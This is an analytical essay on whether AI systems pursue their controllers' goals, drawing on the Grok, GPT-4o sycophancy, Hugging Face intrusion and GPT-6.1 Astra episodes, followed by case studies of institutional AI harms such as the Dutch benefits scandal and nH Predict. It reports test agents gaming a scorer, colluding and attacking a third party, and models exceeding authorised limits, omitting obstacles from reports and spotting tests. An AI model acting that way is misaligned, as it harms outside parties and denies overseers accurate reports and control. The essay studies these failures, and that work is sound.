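Who owns the chips or picks the objective matters less if AI systems don't do what those people want. Kasy expects the person who picks the objective to get what she picked, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect her to get something else. Four episodes from 2025 and 2026 help test these expectations. In each, the company has explained its aim, so outsiders can compare that aim with what the company told or rewarded the system to do, and with what the system did.

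### Grok's instructions

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly on the social network X when people tag it. Like other chatbots, it works from a system prompt, a set of instructions that the developer places before every conversation. In May 2025, Grok began answering unrelated questions with claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said somebody had changed the prompt without permission, and it started publishing its prompts so outsiders could check them.

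In June, Musk complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media" after it gave an answer about political violence that he considered false. In early July, xAI instructed Grok to assume that subjective views from the media are biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and removed the instruction about politically incorrect claims.

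Musk explained Grok's posts by saying it had been "too compliant to user prompts". Autor compared this to the Wizard of Oz telling his visitors to ignore the man behind the curtain. He and Kasy think the posts reflected the values of Grok's owner, and that calling them an engineering fault hides this.

xAI gave a fuller account on 12 July. A change to the software around the model had brought back old instructions for about 16 hours. They described Grok as unafraid to offend people who are politically correct, and told it to match the tone of the post it was answering and to keep its reply engaging. xAI said it had tested the instructions and found that these lines led Grok to echo extremist posts.

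Musk was therefore partly right that Grok was copying users, but it did so because xAI had told it to match their tone. The instructions about political correctness express a political preference, which supports Kasy and Autor. But none of the known instructions asked for praise of Hitler, and xAI moved to stop it within a day. The company had wanted a chatbot that would defy the mainstream press, but the result embarrassed it. Outsiders also have to rely on xAI's account of which instructions caused the behavior.

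Musk's opinions could influence Grok even when nobody asked for them. In the same week, the programmer Simon Willison asked the new Grok 4 which side it supported in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, and saw it search X for Musk's views before answering. He found no instruction to do so in its prompt. xAI explained that the model had no opinion of its own and had searched for what the company or Musk might think.

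When xAI tried to change Grok's politics, it could push the answers in a general direction but couldn't control where each one ended up. New York Times reporters asked Grok 41 political questions under successive versions of its prompt for *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image* (2025). By July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy, but about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues.

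### An update that users liked

OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, though its aim was less political. It updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, to make it more helpful and intuitive, but the new version flattered people. OpenAI said it also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update three days after finishing the release.

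In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that an update to its model had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreement, and the update's combined changes weakened another reward that had limited flattery. The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test specifically for flattery and trusted the users' reactions.

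So the company got more of the approval it measured and less of the good advice it wanted, although it is harder to say in this case what it wanted. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that people who tried the flattering version were more likely to come back to ChatGPT each day, which a company competing for users also wants. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o altogether in August 2025, so many people complained that it restored the model for paying customers within days. OpenAI probably did want some of the flattery. Its decision to withdraw an update that users preferred is some evidence that the update had gone further than its managers intended, though a sceptic could say that OpenAI wanted flattery all along and only withdrew the update because people mocked it.

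A controlled experiment suggests that the problem extends beyond thumbs-up buttons. In *Training Language Models to Be Warm and Empathetic Makes Them Less Reliable and More Sycophantic* (2025), Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher trained five language models to reply more warmly. The training worked, but it had unintended effects. The warm models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher in tasks such as answering factual and medical questions. They were also more likely to agree with a user's false belief, particularly if the user sounded sad. Models trained to be colder did not deteriorate in this way, so retraining alone doesn't explain the result.

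The warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of ability, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the loss of accuracy. The experiment does not show that warmth and accuracy must conflict, and a developer who knew about the problem could presumably reward both.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Grok and GPT-4o went wrong in conversation, where the public could see the results and complain. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, worked for days with little human attention. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses, to decide what safeguards they needed before release. It had switched off some safeguards to see the full extent of the models' abilities. Most of the trouble came from an experimental model that OpenAI never planned to release.

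Each agent had narrow instructions to work alone, in an environment cut off from the internet, and use a weakness in a particular program to retrieve a hidden code. An automated scorer then checked the answer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and some may have had no solution.

In August, OpenAI let three researchers examine what had happened: two from METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and divided up work. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, obtaining some private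 data and gaining control of parts of its systems. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made the intrusion public, OpenAI connected its agents to the attack.

The agents seem to have been trying to pass the test. Wijk and colleagues conclude that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, while OpenAI puts more weight on attempts to look up solutions. Neither account suggests that the agents set out to harm Hugging Face, and one of the company's employees told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

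Many agents had already found the correct code by cheating. They kept going for days because they expected the scorer to check how they had found it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack gained them no points. OpenAI wanted an honest measurement of what its models could do, and it rewarded correct codes. Kasy's remark that AI comes down to a number some human picks doesn't fit this case well, because OpenAI picked the number but the agents acted on a wrong guess about it.

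His argument is more convincing as an explanation of where the behaviour came from. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded cheating, though nobody at the company had chosen to reward it. One agent was supposed to recreate a piece of software, but instead broke into the testing system, copied the original and received a high reward. Attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common during a training run that contributed to the experimental model.

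In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat and then trained it on programming tasks where cheating worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded. When the researchers asked it to help build a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

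They then repeated the training with the same reward but told the model, in a sentence or two, that cheating was acceptable in these tasks. It still cheated almost constantly, but the other misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. Because the researchers chose tasks they knew the model could cheat on, the experiment shows that a habit of cheating can spread to other misbehaviour, but not how often this happens in normal training.

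Some agents read the messages, described the activity as unethical in their written reasoning and refused to join the attack. Between 1% and 6% of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched used the message board. But of the 533 that were active on it at the height of the attack, more than 90% soon joined in. The low overall share is only partly reassuring, because agents that never came across the board had no opportunity to join or refuse.

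OpenAI's own decisions also mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to the same kind of test and decided they didn't need to stop it. According to a New York Times report cited in Görgen's *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (2026), employees had warned managers about weak monitoring months earlier, and the managers had replied that testing had to keep to the release schedule.

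OpenAI later calculated that using ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could make such behaviour more than a hundred times rarer. This is good evidence that developers can do a lot to keep agents under control, though it comes from the company with the most to gain from that conclusion. The outside researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and read over a thousand transcripts, but they did not examine the company's plans to fix the problem.

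### Persistence and permission

By September, OpenAI seemed to have solved much of the problem. It had designed a test based on the July incident. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, did so in almost half of cases when its usual safeguards were off. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the new model of that name never did.

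OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 as an agent that could handle complex work with less human help, but announced on 28 September that it would not. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations.

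One likely reason is that OpenAI wanted two things that conflict. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* describes a model that had become less "lazy", or less likely to give up before finishing a task, but also more willing to carry on without permission. Suppose an accountant asks an agent to complete a company's annual report, but one of the files it needs is protected by a password it hasn't been given. The agent might seem lazy if it stops to ask, but if it finds the password in a colleague's email and finishes the report, a reward for finished reports would teach it to do the same again.

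When OpenAI shelved the model, it had not established that this caused the decline, and it planned to investigate. The reports also describe the faults but not how often they occurred, so they don't show whether GPT-6.1 overstepped its instructions in one task in ten or one in ten thousand.

There are figures for GPT-6 Astra, but they conflict. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tested it in simulated cybersecurity exercises before release. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports how often each model carried out an unauthorised attack by tampering with software that other people rely on.

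| Model | Went beyond the authorised target in OpenAI's test | Completed an unauthorised attack in AISI's simulation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | no figure | 0% (fewer tests) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 29.2% |

GPT-6 Astra was much more obedient than Sol in OpenAI's test but much less obedient in AISI's. Both results can be right. OpenAI wrote its test after the July incident and was working to train that kind of behaviour out of its models, so it may have fixed one way of overstepping and left others. AISI counted completed attacks, so a more capable model could score worse even if it was no more inclined to try. AISI also tested the models without their standard safeguards, and some of the models may have recognised that the exercise wasn't real.

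Those points explain some of the gap, but not all of the behaviour. In some runs, Astra attacked after AISI had explicitly told it that anything not on a list was off limits. Sometimes it noted in its reasoning that an action was out of bounds and went ahead anyway, for instance because it considered the action harmless, so misunderstood instructions don't explain this behaviour.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. OpenAI's own assessment, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found that it behaved about as well as GPT-6 Astra in most tests. But it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports to users, and it showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. OpenAI now considered the model good enough to sell, although the fault in reporting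 remained.

OpenAI's decision to shelve the model is evidence both for and against the premise. The company couldn't fully control what training produced and got a model it did not want, but it found out in time to keep the model from the public. Control over release costs money and depends on tests, so it weakens if models behave better when they recognise a test.

### Failures make news

The four episodes show that AI systems sometimes depart from their controllers' intentions, but not how often. All four are well known because something went wrong. Newspapers don't report that a chatbot translated a letter correctly or that an agent stopped when it should have. About a billion people use OpenAI's products, so even a very rare fault would regularly produce news stories.

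To look at more typical work, OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra through a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from its own use of Codex, its programming agent. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as with Sol. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how common serious misbehaviour is. Flags could have fallen from 20 to 10, which would make it very rare in both models, or from 2,000 to 1,000, which would still be roughly one task in fifty.

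OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to write incriminating things in its reasoning, which the company's monitors read. Some of the improvement could therefore be due to misbehaviour being harder to spot. The company misses other failures entirely. Görgen notes that Transluce, an independent laboratory, discovered that OpenAI's agents had accessed US government websites. News coverage omits undetected disobedience as well as nearly all cases in which AI systems obey.

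Routine tools mostly do what their controllers want, even when that is harmful. A program that ranks job applicants or translates documents does one short task many times, and its controller can check the results and correct it. Such tools make errors and may maximise a poor proxy, but they don't search for ways around their limits. Even with Grok and GPT-4o, which are much less predictable than a ranking program, the companies saw what had gone wrong and reversed it within days.

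Long-running agents are different partly because they have so many more chances to go wrong. If an agent oversteps its limits in one action out of 10,000, it will almost never do so in a task that takes one action. In a task that takes 5,000, the chance that it does so at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^5000 ≈ 39%.

The calculation is too simple because it assumes that each action carries the same risk. The July agents were far more likely to stray when a task was impossible and when other agents encouraged them. But the calculation explains how an agent that seems almost perfectly obedient in short tests could often exceed its authority during a week of work. OpenAI's own figures suggest that companies can reduce the risk with monitoring and tighter limits. Without them, a controller can't yet assume that a long-running agent will pursue her goal only in ways she would accept.

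A better estimate would require a random sample of real tasks from several companies, including long tasks and some that turn out to be impossible. The controller would have to write down the agent's goal and limits beforehand, so that nobody could reinterpret them later. Independent reviewers would then compare the goal and limits with a full record of what the agent did, because the agent's own report might leave things out. Using real tasks would also reduce the problem of models recognising tests.

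The sample would have to be large. If reviewers found no serious violation in 300 tasks, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. To be equally confident that the rate was below 1 in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 tasks without a violation. Repeating the review with each new model would show whether agents were becoming more obedient as they became more capable, or only better at the tests their developers had thought of.

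The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to trace misbehaviour to the training that reinforced it, and to check whether the developer's remedy addresses the cause. Counting violations would not reveal that cause. If researchers could predict from a developer's rewards how its next model would misbehave, and the developer could prevent this by changing those rewards, Kasy would be right that people who choose the objective can get what they choose. If models kept acquiring habits that nobody could trace or remove, that would support Yudkowsky and Soares.

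## What happened to people when institutions handed decisions to AI

A tax authority's risk model or an insurer's tool for forecasting nursing-home stays is much simpler than the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Such systems mostly do what their owners want, so they are a good test of what happens to people when an institution gets what it wants. A Dutch benefits office wanted to stop fraud, American insurers wanted to spend less on care, social networks wanted their users' attention, and a Swedish screening programme wanted to find breast cancer with less work for its radiologists.

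### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state pays part of many parents' childcare costs in advance and checks their claims later, which helps families but makes fraud easy. From 2011, before anyone had built a model, politicians pressed the benefits office, a branch of the tax authority, to make fighting fraud its main goal. The pressure grew when it emerged that a criminal group had brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses, claimed benefits in their names and sent them home with a little cash.

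In 2013 the office began using a model to decide which applications its staff should check. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2020), a report by the Dutch data protection authority, reconstructs how it worked. The model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications. It compared each new application with these on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare, and gave it a risk score between 0 and 1. An employee said that the 100 highest-scoring applications went to staff each month, while the office wrote that staff in principle checked every application scoring above 0.8. Staff checking an application couldn't see why the model had picked it. During the check, the office could withhold the family's money and demand documents.

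One indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch. Foreigners must live in the country lawfully to qualify for the benefit, but the model had no indicator for lawful residence and used citizenship alone. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found this unlawful and discriminatory. The office had already dropped the indicator in October 2018, but only because retraining showed that it no longer helped predict errors. In a later letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the government drew attention to another indicator. This was how long an applicant had held a Dutch citizen number, which can also single out immigrants.

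A model trained on past checks can reproduce the suspicions of the staff who chose what to check. Suppose 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 foreign applicants make mistakes equally often, in 10% of cases, and staff check 100 of the Dutch applications and 200 of the foreign ones. They find 10 mistakes among the Dutch applications and 20 among the foreign ones. If the model treats unchecked applications as correct, foreigners will seem twice as likely to make mistakes, and it will send more of their applications to staff for checking. This risk is hard to rule out in an office whose investigators also looked at nationality themselves. In July 2013, for example, an employee requested a monthly list of all applicants' nationalities, to look for sudden increases in claims from any one group.

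The checks alone would have caused delay and worry, but the repayment demands and stopped payments that followed ruined people. Until October 2019, the office and the courts treated the benefit as all or nothing. A mother who had received €12,000 and couldn't prove she had paid her €300 share might have to repay the whole €12,000. Investigators also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they suspected the parents' childminding agency.

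By the end of 2025, 69,577 people had applied for redress and the government had recognised 43,753 parents as victims, according to *Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie Toeslagen* (Palmen, 2026), by the minister responsible for compensation. They were victims of the whole enforcement system, and nobody knows how many of them the model selected. At 100 applications a month, it would have picked about 8,000 by late 2019, which suggests that most of the victims came to the office's attention in other ways. The model could have picked more if staff checked every application scoring above 0.8. The government has considered compensation for the use of the model separately, and a study sent to the Eerste Kamer (2024), the upper house, examined how staff had treated the applications the model selected.

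The number of victims is in dispute. The newspaper NRC reported in June 2026 that at least 20,000 parents had received compensation wrongly. In a letter published by the Ministerie van Financiën (2026), Palmen called this incorrect and incomplete. She argued that old mailing records prove only that the office sent a standard letter, not how the parent responded, and she refused to reopen cases because parents had been promised certainty. The first assessments also missed about 14,740 parents who were recognised as victims after a fuller review.

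One family's losses are on record because the children sued. De Dagelijkse Standaard's *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat* reports that the office reclaimed, withheld or offset more than €200,000 from their mother, some of it rightly. After it seized part of her wages, she kept €1,359 of a gross monthly salary of about €3,718, and she said she lost two homes because of the debts. On 25 November 2026, a court in The Hague held the state liable to her three children as well, because it had taken too little account of their interests. The ruling doesn't automatically cover other children. Members of parliament Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) have questioned the government about it in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*.

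It took years to change the goal. The national ombudsman criticised the office's harshness in 2017, and journalists and members of parliament kept asking questions. In October 2019 the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, gave up the all-or-nothing reading of the law. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice") that ministers, parliament and the courts had all failed these families, and the government resigned a month later. According to another letter to the Tweede Kamer, the office stopped using the model in November 2019 because it needed the staff for a growing backlog of objections and complaints. Managers abolished the model in July 2020 because it didn't comply with data protection law.

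Each recognised parent gets back what the office wrongly reclaimed and receives at least €30,000 in total. The average is about €40,400. The state had paid out more than €1.7 billion by the end of 2025, according to answers given to the Eerste Kamer (2026). Parents who lost more, such as a house or a job, can claim further damages, and about 26,000 will probably do so. Only 3,300 had received such damages by March 2026, and the committee originally responsible for these claims would have needed another 15 years to clear its queue, according to Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026).

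The government wants to finish compensating its victims by the end of 2027. But Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* reports that four in five claimants choose a foundation that settles about 300 claims a month and would need to settle at least 675 to meet that deadline. Courts had threatened the state with penalty payments for missing its deadlines, but in June 2026 the Council of State concluded that these payments no longer worked as an incentive to pay victims on time.

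### Forecasting how long a patient should need care

Medicare is the US government's health insurance, mainly for people over 65. More than half of the people on Medicare have chosen a private version called Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays an insurer a set amount for each member. The insurer keeps much of what it doesn't spend on care, so its managers have a direct interest in spending less. A stay in a nursing or rehabilitation facility after an operation or a stroke is among the most expensive care they can refuse.

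nH Predict is a program from naviHealth, a company that UnitedHealth, the largest of these insurers, bought in 2020. It compares a patient with records of earlier patients and forecasts how many days of such care she will need. The news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers had told naviHealth's staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the forecast, and later within 1%. For a forecast of 17 days, 1% is about four hours.

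*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, examined how the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers used AI. Testimony submitted to the North Dakota Legislative Assembly (2025) repeats the report's figures for one of them, UnitedHealthcare. Between 2019 and 2022, its refusal rate for post-hospital care rose from 8.7% to 22.7%, and its refusal rate for nursing homes rose ninefold. Humana, also one of the three, refused requests for post-hospital care at 16 times its overall refusal rate, according to Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealth, CVS and Humana increasingly deploy AI and deny post-acute care claims*.

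These figures don't prove that nH Predict caused the increase. They cover requests for permission to enter a facility, while the complaints about nH Predict mostly concern people who were already in one when the insurer stopped paying. UnitedHealthcare also changed its staff and procedures in the same years, and a rise in refusals doesn't show how many of the refused patients needed the care. Blumenthal (2025), the senator who led the investigation, acknowledged in a letter that the insurers deny the technology made the final decisions. But if STAT is right about the targets, employees had to stay within 1% of a forecast, which left them little to decide.

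Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023. In February 2025, a judge dismissed several of their claims but let them argue that the company had broken its contracts, which promise that doctors and other clinical staff will make decisions. The two sides are still disputing evidence. InsuranceNewsNet's *Senators press UnitedHealthcare and other Medicare Advantage giants over payment denials* reports that in March 2026 another judge let the families seek documents going back to 2017, partly because of the Senate's figures. No court has yet decided whether UnitedHealth used the tool unlawfully.

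Patients win about nine in ten appeals, and the families allege on that basis that nH Predict is wrong 90% of the time. But people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the win rate doesn't show how often it is wrong overall. Across Medicare Advantage in 2022, patients and their doctors challenged about one refusal in ten and won more than eight in ten of those challenges, so roughly 8 of every 100 refusals were reversed and 92 stood. The serious problem is that an insurer could be wrong in far more than 8 of every 100 refusals and still keep most of the savings, because a frail person who has just left hospital rarely has the strength for a dispute and may have to pay for her care while she waits.

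Outside pressure has not clearly changed the goal. In a July letter to UnitedHealthcare, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) noted that the large insurers now claim to be making prior authorisation, the requirement to get approval before treatment, less burdensome. But according to more recent federal findings quoted by the senators, UnitedHealthcare refused 66% of requests for admission to rehabilitation hospitals, while 16 smaller insurers refused 41% on average. Differences between their patients may explain some of that gap.

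### Paying contractors for spending they prevent

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, rarely required prior authorisation until 1 January 2026, when a programme called WISeR began in six states. Six companies now use AI to review requests for certain treatments that the government considers prone to waste. The government chose the goal of lower spending and tied the companies' pay to it.

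CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, pays the company a percentage of what it would have spent on the refused treatment, adjusted for how accurate and prompt the company's reviews are. The company earns nothing for refusals that patients or doctors later overturn, according to the rules quoted in PYA's *Is WISeR Wise?*. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) explains that CMS believes this rewards companies for getting decisions right the first time, and that CMS will monitor refusals and cut payments if it finds failings. A qualified clinician must also review every refusal.

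Whether these protections are enough depends on how many wrongful refusals CMS notices. Suppose a company receives 10% of the money its refusals save Medicare, and each treatment costs $10,000. If the company refuses 20 requests for treatments that Medicare shouldn't cover, it earns $20,000. If it also refuses 10 valid requests and patients overturn one of those refusals, it earns another $9,000. CMS would have to cut the company's total pay by about 31% to cancel the gain from the wrongful refusals. But if CMS judged accuracy only by successful appeals, it would see one mistake in 30 refusals. Regularly checking a random sample of refusals would help it find the other nine.

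The programme's goal of cutting useless treatment is more defensible than its payment method, since Medicare does pay for treatment that doesn't help patients. *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model*, by the health policy research organisation KFF, found that most of the spending covered by the programme goes on skin substitutes for wounds, whose average price has risen sharply. KFF expected only a modest effect in the first year because the programme covers few patients and a small share of Medicare's spending.

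In early data that hospitals gave Congress in April 2026, approvals took considerably longer under the new system, according to BHM Healthcare Solutions' *Early WISeR Model Data Shows Rising Delays in Medicare Prior Authorization*. Hospitals have a reason to publicise delays, because they lose money when Medicare refuses a treatment, and the new system may speed up with use. The data also don't show whether patients went without care they needed. The digital rights group EFF complains that the public knows little about the software the companies use. Congress may end the programme before better evidence arrives. A finding by its own auditors has opened a way to repeal it, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*.

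### Posts that hold attention and posts that people want

Social networks give people things they may not want, rather than refusing requests as insurers do. The companies that run the networks choose the goal, which is usually predicted engagement, such as whether a user will click, reply or keep scrolling. These companies can argue that users want what they are shown, since nobody forces them to click.

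In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested that argument on Twitter, now X. In February 2023 they collected the posts that Twitter's ranking chose for 806 users, along with the newest posts from accounts those users followed. The users rated both sets, so the researchers didn't have to infer what they liked from their clicks. Among political posts, 62% of those chosen by the ranking expressed anger, compared with 52% of the newest ones, and 46% attacked the other political side, compared with 38%. Users said the ranked posts made them feel worse about their political opponents, and they did not prefer the political posts the ranking chose for them.

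The researchers then worked out what users would have seen if Twitter had ranked posts by how much people said they wanted them. Those feeds would have contained less anger and hostility, but they may also have shown users less from the other side, because people tend to rate their opponents' posts poorly. So replacing the company's goal with users' own preferences would reduce one problem but might worsen another. The study provides little evidence about ranking outside politics, where a feed that picks out popular recipes, for example, may suit people very well.

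*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested whether hostile posts change people's attitudes by altering real feeds on X for ten days during the 2024 US election campaign. A browser extension used a language model to identify posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic actions. It moved these posts down the feed for some of the 1,256 participants, chosen at random, and up for others. Seeing fewer of them made people feel warmer towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them colder by a similar amount. These posts also made people sadder and angrier straight away.

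A two-point change is small for one person, but the researchers compare it with roughly three years of change in how Americans feel about the other party. They changed the feeds without X's permission or help. Nobody knows whether the effect would last or add up over years of use.

In an earlier experiment, Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to show thousands of Facebook and Instagram users the newest posts first, instead of a ranked feed, for three months around the 2020 election. Polarisation did not change significantly. This is compatible with the result on X, because showing the newest posts first doesn't remove hostile posts, and users saw more political content. They also spent much less time on the platforms, so a company that sells advertising has a good reason to keep the ranking.

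In March 2026, two American juries ruled against technology companies in cases about harm to children. One case was brought by Kaley, now 20, who started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and said they had contributed to her depression and suicidal thoughts. Her lawyers blamed features such as endless feeds, autoplay and notifications. CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges* reports that a Los Angeles jury found both companies negligent and awarded her $6 million, of which Meta owes 70%. A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking state laws against child exploitation.

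The Los Angeles verdict is weaker evidence of causation than the experiments. Kaley had to prove only that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm, according to Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial*. Meta pointed to her turbulent home life, and YouTube's data showed that she watched its endlessly scrolling short videos for an average of about a minute a day. The judge told jurors to disregard what the posts contained, because US law largely protects companies from liability for what their users publish. But the jury also concluded that the companies knew their products could harm children and gave too little warning. That finding doesn't depend on how much of Kaley's illness they caused.

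Both companies said they would appeal, and in June the judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Meta's share of the damages is $4.2 million, less than it earns in 15 minutes. The case matters more as a test for the many similar ones still to come, since a thousand such awards would cost Meta $4.2 billion. Damages on that scale could give the companies a financial reason to change their products, but the verdict doesn't specify what their feeds should maximise instead.

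### Screening for breast cancer in Sweden

In Sweden, two radiologists normally examine every mammogram, an X-ray used to screen for breast cancer. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could safely take over part of this work. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to the usual double reading or to reading supported by Transpara, a program that gives each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. In the AI-supported group, one radiologist read the images that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists made the decisions.

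Radiologists are scarce, so the screening service wanted to save work as well as find cancer. The trial counted the cancers each method missed, rather than looking only at the time saved. It did this by following the women and recording interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear result and before the next screening is due.

| Outcome | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
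| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Radiologists' reading work | 44% less | — |

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, summarises the trial's main results, which appeared in stages up to 2026. There were 12% fewer interval cancers with AI support, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial was designed to test whether AI support was meaningfully worse on this measure, and it established that it was not. An early analysis of 80,033 women, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, also found that the service called back slightly more women for further tests with AI support, 2.2% instead of 2.0%, with the same rate of false alarms.

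The number of extra cancers found probably overstates the benefit to patients. With about 53,000 women in each group, AI support found roughly 75 more cancers but prevented only about 11 interval cancers. Some of the others would have been found at the next screening, and finding them earlier may help. But some may have grown so slowly that they would never have caused harm, and the women with those cancers were treated unnecessarily. The expert panel is optimistic because most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones that had not spread. Small cancers can still be harmless, though, and the trial can't yet show whether AI support saves lives.

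Newer versions of the software may not help much with the cancers that screening misses. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found that, in Norwegian data, a newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. The share stayed at about 45% for interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings.

### Whether better software or easier appeals would have helped

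The Swedish service and the American insurers both wanted to save money and staff time, so the wish to cut costs doesn't explain the harm on its own, and what each institution counted explains more of it.

| Institution | What it counted | What it left out | What changed the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch benefits office | Incorrect claims and money recovered | What families lost | Courts, journalists and parliament, after years |
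| Private Medicare plans | Spending on care | Recovery of patients who lost cover | Nothing decisive so far |
| WISeR | Spending prevented, adjusted for accuracy and speed | The cost of waiting | Congress may repeal it |
| Social networks | Clicks, replies and time | Whether users wanted what they saw | Lawsuits, still under appeal |
| Swedish screening | Cancers found and missed, false alarms, work | Long-term survival, so far | No need |

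More accurate software would not have saved most of the Dutch families. A perfect model would have found every parent who had made a small mistake, and under the all-or-nothing rule each would have owed a full year's benefit. A perfect model resolved the conflict in the invented benefits agency because only people who owed money had anything to fear. But the Dutch punishment was out of proportion to the mistake, so greater accuracy could have made matters worse for honest but careless parents.

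How an insurer uses nH Predict's forecasts matters more than how good they are. Suppose similar patients need between 10 and 30 days of care, and 17 on average. A forecast of 17 days may be correct as an average and useful for planning a patient's discharge, but if the insurer treats it as a limit, payment ends too soon for everyone who needs longer. Better software could narrow the range for each patient, but an insurer that wanted to spend less could still pay for fewer days than the forecast.

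Greater accuracy does the most harm in a feed. If hostile posts hold people's attention, a system that predicts attention better will find more of them. In Sweden, by contrast, better predictions mean fewer missed cancers, because the radiologists use them to decide where to look. The same program could do harm if a screening service counted only the work it saved. The service could let the program clear every low-risk image without a radiologist, and would not learn how many cancers the program had missed unless it tracked the women's health afterwards.

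Appeals help only if people can use them and the judge applies a fair rule. Dutch parents could go to court, but for years judges upheld the demand for full repayment. The staff who checked applications didn't know why the model had selected a particular one, so parents could hardly challenge the choice. Most Medicare patients who appeal win, but nine in ten refusals go unchallenged. If an insurer had to send every refusal of nursing care to an independent doctor, it would gain much less from patients being too exhausted to appeal. Users of a social network see a long series of posts, so they have no comparable decision to appeal.

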